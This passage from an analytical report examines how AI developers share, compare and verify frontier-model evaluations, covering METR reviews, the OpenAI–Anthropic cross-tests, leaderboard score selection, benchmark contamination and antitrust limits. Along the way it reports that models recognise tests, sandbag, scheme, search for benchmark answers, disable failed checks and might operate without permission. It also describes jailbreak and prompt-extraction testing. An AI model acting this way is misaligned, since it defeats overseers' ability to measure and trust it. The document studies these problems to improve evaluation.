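- When an AI model grades the answers, its instructions can affect the score.

The Network wants evaluators to record these settings, keep full logs (including the grader's), report the uncertainty and compare AI graders with human ones on a sample. It also wants them to look for cheating by models, such as searching the web for a benchmark's answers or disabling the checks they have failed. These requests build on an earlier consensus. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members agreed evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable.

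The Network wants laboratories to score answers the same way for every model, but not to use exactly the same prompts in every case. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, requiring every laboratory to use one prompt would make their results agree on a score that is too low.

Testers who adjust their prompts should do so on one set of tasks and report results on another. Otherwise they will tune the prompts to the quirks of the test and overestimate the model's ability. The Network suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Scoring fewer tasks makes the result less certain. If the two laboratories in the example each had 400 tasks and used three-quarters of them for tuning, they would report on 100, and an E of 1.15 would fall to 0.57. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb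 and says evaluators with very large sets need not tune on so many. But dangerous-capability tasks are expensive to write, and a laboratory may not have many to spare.

Its advice on avoiding faulty copies of a model could make agreement less informative. It says evaluators should check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a broken installation, but if evaluators look hard for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's, they will remove the errors that cause disagreement and leave those that cause agreement. They could avoid this by recording their first result before looking at the developer's, and by publishing any later correction with the reason for it.

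The guide also leaves out the tests that worry rival developers most. It covers automated tests, mainly of capability, that others have already written. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of propensity, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Following the guide would not have been enough to reproduce OpenAI's verdict on Astra, because that verdict relied partly on expert judgement and concerned a model acting on its own. The AI Security Institute says the Network will pay particular attention to agents next.

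### When every laboratory misses the same ability

Laboratories that follow all of this advice can still all underestimate what a model can do. If they each allow one attempt per task, they may agree on a success rate of 10% and miss the 65% that an attacker with ten attempts could reach in the earlier example. Like the owners of British Association coils, they would have confirmed only that they agreed with one another.

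Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledged this problem in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025. They wrote that their elicitation still had "a long way to go" before they could claim to be near the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker might reach. The institute also thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Models and methods have changed a great deal since then, but it is no easier to tell how close evaluators are to that ceiling.

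Physicists found the error in the ohm by remeasuring it more carefully and by different methods. Evaluators can do something similar by including a team with much more time and money than the others. If that team gets a far higher score, the agreement among the other teams is little evidence that their scores are accurate.

An organiser could also use the chemist's method of adding a known amount of lead to a sample. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which perform a task well only when the prompt contains a secret password. The organiser could send such a model to each laboratory without the password and see how much of the hidden ability each one recovers. This would test each laboratory against a known answer, which an ordinary evaluation lacks. The test would be imperfect, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one nobody has thought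 to look for.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a watch on trial at Kew, people can perform better because they are being tested. Organisers of proficiency tests have long known that laboratories may take special care with a sample they recognise as a test, such as by giving it to their best analyst or measuring it several times. Some schemes therefore disguise the sample as an ordinary customer's.

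AI models can also recognise tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined early versions of the model for signs of misaligned behaviour and found no significant evidence of serious problems. But the model said so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much more without substantial further experiments, which would have taken considerable time, and it gave no formal assessment.

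This is more useful to a competitor than a clean result would have been, because it shows how little the good behaviour proved. It is not evidence that the model was hiding anything, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. In 2025, Anthropic looked for a difference in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognising a test. In some scenarios, the model's behaviour got worse. The experiment requires access to the model's inner workings, so an outside laboratory could not repeat it through an ordinary connection.

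Evaluators can count the remarks a model makes about being tested, but the Network warns that the absence of such remarks "does not rule out the presence of evaluation awareness". Measuring awareness that a model does not express is still an open research problem. The Network asks evaluators to report any evaluation awareness they observe and to discuss how it might affect the result.

Repeating an evaluation in several laboratories does not help much if the model can tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises an evaluation from the style of its tasks will probably recognise it in every laboratory that uses them, and the laboratories will then agree on how the model behaves when it detects a test. The risk is greatest for tests of propensity, where a model has only to behave well for the length of the test. In tests of capability, the risk is sandbagging, where a model deliberately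 underperforms. A comparison would be more convincing if some laboratories built their tests from real working sessions, with nothing to mark them as tests, and the organiser checked whether the model behaved differently in them.

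## What evaluation results do AI developers already share?

AI developers already share many of their evaluation results, but how much they share varies greatly by audience. Anybody can read a system card. Six companies exchange confidential warnings through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and some developers give government institutes unpublished details. A few outside evaluators have examined internal models and documents and published their conclusions, sometimes without much of the evidence.

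### System cards

AI developers share evaluation results in public system cards, which competitors can read, but most of these results come from developers' tests of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about two per card from anyone else. The same outside evaluators recur in different companies' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Because rivals rely on the same evaluators, a flaw in one evaluator's method may affect several companies' cards.

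A result is also hard to use if the developer does not describe the test properly. Reports often contained too little information for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests, so in August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of reporting the team considers exemplary. Developers can check a report against the criteria before publishing it, and readers can use them to assess the finished report.

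*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, all written before the standard existed. The study notes that several developers already share many evaluation details privately with organisations such as national AI safety institutes, but argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

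STREAM would give a competitor much of what it needs to interpret a score, but the first version covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's cyberattack tests of Astra. Like refereeing, STREAM also cannot establish that a report is true or complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

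The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at companies more broadly. For its summer edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Two of the six sets of grades bear on evaluation results:

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ |
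| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| xAI | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

The first column is less relevant than its title suggests, because a company could score well on most of its ten indicators and still publish very little about how it tests its models. Five of the indicators concern voluntary commitments, including whether the company answered the Index's own survey or endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Two concern publishing the instructions and rules that guide a model's behaviour. The other three cover incident reports, openness about extreme risks and the company's position on regulation.

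The risk assessment column is more relevant, since it covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside review. No company scored above a C+. But the panel members chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute publishes only their average grades, so readers cannot tell whether all seven members agreed about a company or disagreed as much as the NeurIPS committees did.

### Warnings between competitors

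The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and explains that the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

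- Flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data.
- Threats from people who try to break into or manipulate a model, including who they are and how they work.
- "Capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The third category could cover an evaluation result. A developer that found a dangerous new ability in its own model could warn the other five before publishing anything, and they could check their own models for it.

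In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information in all three categories. The Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The members have also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" requests in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. These datasets may be the Forum's most useful contribution to comparing results, because companies can use them to test their models on the same questions. The Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to publish.

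The update gives no figures for how much each company contributed and names no model that anyone changed as a result. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot find out what obligations the members have to one another. The members also have commercial reasons to use the channel. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary that credits Bloomberg.

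Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In a brief on sharing information and reporting incidents, it also called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

The Forum's exchanges resemble the letters that reached Jones in Calcutta, except that nobody reads them to a wider meeting or prints them afterwards. Members can benefit from a warning that a model is dangerous without proving anything to the public. But to check a result suggesting that a model is safe, a rival would need the test settings and logs, which the Forum's three categories do not mention.

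### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results at the same time in late August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the same kind of connection that paying customers use, and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models that would otherwise have interfered with the other's tests.

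OpenAI reported a mixture of good and bad results for its competitor:

- In one set of tests, OpenAI hid a secret phrase in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. The Claude models did about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models, or slightly better.
- The Claude models were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, however, they matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by the AI system that graded the answers.
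- On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.
- In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse when it was allowed to reason first.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found no serious misalignment, and o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to comply with harmful requests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

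The exercise was useful mainly because it tested each company's models on questions their developer had not written. OpenAI thought some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios were useful for this reason. But each company brought its own tests, so unlike the interlaboratory comparisons chemists use for lead in water, the exercise did not produce two independent measurements of the same thing. It also did not establish whether either company had run its earlier tests honestly.

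OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons and sweeping conclusions. For one test, its staff found conversations in which particular OpenAI models had failed, then replayed them word for word to the other models. This gave Claude an advantage because nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses. A fairer test would have given the attackers equal time with every model. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the results covered models it had already begun to replace.

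Both companies took a commercial risk by publishing. VentureBeat reported that they expected the results to help businesses choose between models. A company therefore has a reason to take part or decline depending on how well it expects to do. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common software and standards would make future rounds easier, so technical difficulty is probably not the main obstacle.

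### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried a different arrangement in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it see material that they would not show one another, and METR reported on all four together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, explains the procedure:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.
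2. METR combined this information with its own tests and public evidence, and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes after hearing from them, but they had no right to approve the report.
5. At the top, METR stated whether it had left out anything important. Except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information mattered to its conclusions.

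METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have begun to operate without permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down.

The redaction statement solves part of a problem that the Royal Society's readers had with confidential referees. A competitor still cannot see the redacted evidence, but someone who has seen it says publicly whether it matters. The competitor has to trust METR's judgement, and METR was candid about the pressures on it. Its staff depend on good relations with the companies, so they challenged relatively few redactions. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was hard to defend and not very relevant to the main question. They also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though rivals would want to make them.

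Any participant could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so companies other than the four named in the report may have started and then left. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability" and that later assessments should have clearer rules on disclosure.

Payment is less of a problem here than it was at Kew. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. But an evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access. METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of testing one model at each release. This could make access more predictable and would cover models that a company uses internally before the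 public hears of them.

### Referees who can see the private version

METR also reviews individual developers' reports, much as a referee would, and publishes its reviews. The practice began as an experiment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

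In 1831, Whewell wanted the Royal Society to publish referees' reports, but the Society gave up because the referees were too polite. METR (2026) was more critical when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates AI research. It wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

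A review of the August report shows what a referee can learn from confidential access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

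The difference mattered because Anthropic's judgement depended on a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A referee who had only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to that threshold.

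The terms of these reviews vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But under such terms, readers cannot tell from the published reviews whether the company has vetoed others.

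In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic presents this access as a substitute for publishing information that could help malicious users or competitors.

The first large test of the new terms was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, which METR published in early November. METR saw a great deal of evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this, and did so at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

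A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy within a week. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public but not from Parliament.

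The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra has a more basic objection to relying on private access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that an auditor needs clear claims to check and settled methods for checking them, and that research on losing control of AI has neither. If experts still disagree about what the evidence means, more of them need to see it. This is a strong objection to treating METR's conclusion as final, but METR's reviews still give outsiders something to argue about, including the 1.97 figure, which nobody outside Anthropic would otherwise have known about.

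### Who gets access, and on whose terms

Most outside evaluators see much less than METR did. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that most third-party evaluations have not included access to the developer's live internal systems, so evaluators have struggled to judge whether the developer's safeguards work there.

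Developers say they value outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes it as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and supply expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on how to design such tests. But a developer can usually still decide which outsiders can test its models and when. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute.

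An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they have complied with it. Like the outside review in Anthropic's own policy, the audit checks compliance and does not have to assess the quality of the evaluations.

### Do companies change anything?

Publishing an outside evaluator's finding does little good if the developer ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers respond to such findings. They collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

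The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. For 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

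Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that had no documented response. A developer might fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or correct it in the next model without crediting anyone. But a competitor reading the original finding, like the researchers, cannot tell whether the problem still exists. The researchers found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

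METR's *Updates* lists an example of a clearer record, an October 2025 summary of METR's recommendations on OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models and what OpenAI did about them. The *Journal of the Asiatic Society of Bengal* similarly printed Turnour's correction of Prinsep within months, so its readers could find both the mistake and the correction there. Casper and his colleagues, by contrast, had to search for companies' responses themselves.

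### What a learned society would still have to supply

Together, these channels already do several of the jobs that the Asiatic Society and its successors did for scholars, but in different places and for different readers.

| Job | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Put results on record under the author's name | Developers, in system cards |
| Carry private correspondence | The Frontier Model Forum, for six companies |
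| Judge a report and publish the criticism | METR, when a developer gives it access |
| Let rivals test each other's work | OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2025 |
| Print claims, objections and corrections together | None of these channels |
| Record the assessments that companies abandon or veto | None of these channels |
| Choose evaluators independently of the companies they assess | None of these channels |

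The last three jobs all require a body that the developer under review does not control. METR publishes its criticisms of Anthropic's reports on its own website. Anthropic can reply on its own site or not at all, and no editor has the standing to ask for an answer. A shared journal could print the report, the review and the reply together, and return to them when the developer releases its next model. It could also announce each assessment at the start, so that readers would notice if a company withdrew.

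The choice of evaluators may be harder to change. The members of the Asiatic Society elected one another, so a new contributor did not need the approval of the people whose work he might criticise. An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's approval, because the developer controls access to the model. The AEF-1 standard for third-party evaluations and a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may eventually give evaluators some backing from outside the companies.

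None of these channels certifies that a result is correct. The Asiatic Society didn't either, but it gave its readers a regular place to publish and dispute findings. A place like that would be useful to AI developers even if nobody were ready to certify a model as safe.

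## What must AI developers keep secret, and what does that break in the comparison?

Members of the Asiatic Society usually wanted readers to see their evidence, as Prinsep did when he printed his alphabet. AI developers withhold much of the equivalent evidence, sometimes for good reasons. Their secrets are of six kinds:

| Secret | Who could suffer from disclosure | Scholarly practice it blocks |
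|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and the public if a thief removes the safeguards | Replication without the developer's permission |
| Training data and methods | The developer, and people whose personal data it used | Criticism, since outsiders cannot look for contamination |
| Elicitation techniques | The developer, and the public if a technique brings out dangerous abilities | Replication |
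| Unreleased capabilities | The developer, whose plans rivals would learn | Priority and early criticism |
| Hazardous details | The public | Criticism and correction |
| Test questions | Everyone who relies on the test | Correction |

Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A rival can repeat most tests without a copy if the developer lets it send questions to the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched off. Experiments on a model's inner workings, such as Anthropic's suppression of the patterns linked to recognising a test, require deeper access.

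Elicitation techniques are harder to share, because a method that improves a model's performance on a hacking test may also make the model more useful to paying customers. The Frontier Model Forum accepts in its report on third-party assessments that replication may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum warns that perfect replication may be impossible where the techniques would reveal sensitive information or depend on a company's intellectual property. It also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary".

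When a developer withholds information, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is protecting the public or its own business. Anthropic gave both reasons together when it presented METR's access as a substitute for publication. Developers could make redaction notices more useful by stating who would be harmed by disclosure, as well as whether the missing material matters.

### Why publishing costs a developer more than a scholar

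Hincks and Rawlinson wanted credit for deciphering Akkadian, and they could get it only by publishing. An AI developer makes money by selling access to its models, whether or not it publishes its tests. If it does publish, rivals can use its good methods without paying for them, and a bad result may lose it a customer.

Speaking openly can also expose developers to lawsuits. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that an illegal agreement to slow AI development had harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust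 waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would not wait for one. Whatever the court decides, company lawyers now have another reason to discourage such statements.

Developers still gain from publishing some results. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected a system in use, and publishing them advertised the model's ability. Developers may publish results like these and leave out the awkward ones, which is a danger for competitors.

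### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, which developers use in their publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests. They found that a few developers could test many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard in the months before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

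Most of the team worked at Cohere, a competing developer, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they also ran an experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

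These gaps reflect small differences in votes. On the site's scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a contest with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the time and a 38-point lead about 55%. But a developer that can choose among many scores will tend to pick one that is too high by chance. If equally good variants have independent scores with standard error *s*, the best score will be too high by about *c* × *s* on average, where *c* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The margins of error in Cohere's experiment suggest that *s* was about ten points, so the best of 27 equal models would look about 20 points better than it was.

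The organisers disputed much of the study in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They replied that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped, that LMArena's testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit variants. They estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. They are right that chance could explain the gap between the identical copies, but a developer that chooses its best score benefits from that kind of chance, and if the score appears in a system card, no new votes come in to correct it.

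In a safety evaluation, a developer might prefer the lowest score. Suppose a model can solve 54% of a large pool of hacking tasks, and the developer considers 50% dangerous. A test on 100 of these tasks has a standard error of about five points. If the developer runs ten such tests on different tasks and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 46%. Every answer in the reported test could be genuine, and a referee who checked its logs would find nothing wrong.

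Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site instead planned to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

### Why a published test can stop working

Publishing an AI test can ruin it, because the next model may train on the questions and answers, whereas the text of the edicts at Girnar stays the same however many people study it. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a set of tasks and has memorised the correct answers to a random fifth of them from another model's published attempts. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%.

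Contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous capability, which wastes effort but errs on the side of caution. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, contamination can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may learn to refuse the published requests and still comply when they are reworded. A competitor looking for reassurance should worry more about the second case.

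Keeping the questions private protects the test, but readers then have to trust whoever holds them. The dispute over FrontierMath was about this trust. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that would take specialists hours or days. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not danger, but safety evaluators also need hard questions that no model has seen. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email each other about the problems.

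On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the company's role.

Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. A rival therefore needed OpenAI's permission to examine the problems on which OpenAI had announced its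 record.

An Epoch staff member apologised in the LessWrong discussion and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them, by scoring many experimental models and keeping the changes that helped. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was legitimate but wrote that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete".

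Later results do not suggest that OpenAI cheated. On a harder set of 48 private problems, OpenAI had the solutions to 28, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 it could not have seen. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but if the model had memorised the solutions, it should have done better on the 28 that OpenAI had.

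Epoch's limited knowledge of OpenAI's methods was a separate obstacle. OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, and Epoch got a different result. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's possible explanations, which included better software around the model, more computing time and a different selection of problems. Epoch could not tell which explanation was right because, it wrote, "We lack full insight into their methods."

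Keeping the problems private also made mistakes in the test harder to find. In May 2026 Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and in June it released a new version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. Some errors may have gone uncorrected for a year and a half. Readers might have found them sooner if Epoch had published the problems, but publishing them would have spoiled the test.

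After the corrections, every model scored higher but their order changed little, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A customer choosing the best model would have lost little by using the faulty test, but a developer with a fixed danger threshold could have made a serious mistake, because marking correct answers wrong makes every model look less capable than it is.

Some tests can be public. Epoch AI also runs one on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Anybody can read the questions, but models can't memorise an answer until somebody has found it. Epoch compares the date of each solution with the date a model's training data ends. By the end of October 2026, people or models had solved 17 of the problems, all after the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch had tested. In an equivalent test for cyberattacks, models could look for unknown flaws in real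 software. The questions could be public, but the answers would be dangerous until somebody had fixed the flaws.

### What may rivals lawfully tell each other?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering the parties' justifications. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

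Two developers probably run little risk if they publish test results for models already on sale or agree on how to count attempts at a task. The risk is greater if they privately exchange results for unreleased models, since those can reveal what a rival is about to sell and when. It is greatest if they also agree that each will hold a model back. A journal open to customers and smaller competitors should therefore cause less concern than a private channel, provided that its editors do not pass release plans between developers.

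American authorities have given companies little guidance on this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, urged them to apply the rule of reason to work on standards and safety testing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for "safe harbors", categories of cooperation that companies could enter without fear of prosecution.

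Lawyers disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. According to Just Security, company lawyers cannot confidently let their researchers contact people at rival companies about security problems. Lawfare argues that even a perceived risk can deter cautious companies. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The record partly supports Miller, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and six companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum.

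In the autumn of 2026, AI companies complicated the debate by asking Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. These objections apply much less to publishing test results, which does not require anyone to delay a product.

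A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 is narrower. Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) describes it as protecting developers that collaborate in good faith solely to address certain AI security risks. It would create an affirmative defence, so a company could still face a lawsuit but would win if it proved that it had met the conditions. According to PolicyRisk, these include written notice to the Justice Department and limits on how companies use the information, and the bill would also protect what companies submit from public disclosure. Such a law would help with private warnings more than with a journal.

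### What changes when a developer has shareholders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. That September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had described the difficulty both companies faced in convincing investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

American securities law requires a listed company to file regular reports, announce certain events promptly, and avoid false or misleading statements about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The company does not have to reveal everything investors would like to know. If Anthropic had to delay a major model because of a safety evaluation, the delay might well be material. Anthropic could then have to explain the delay and its likely effect on revenue,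 but it would not normally have to publish the evaluation.

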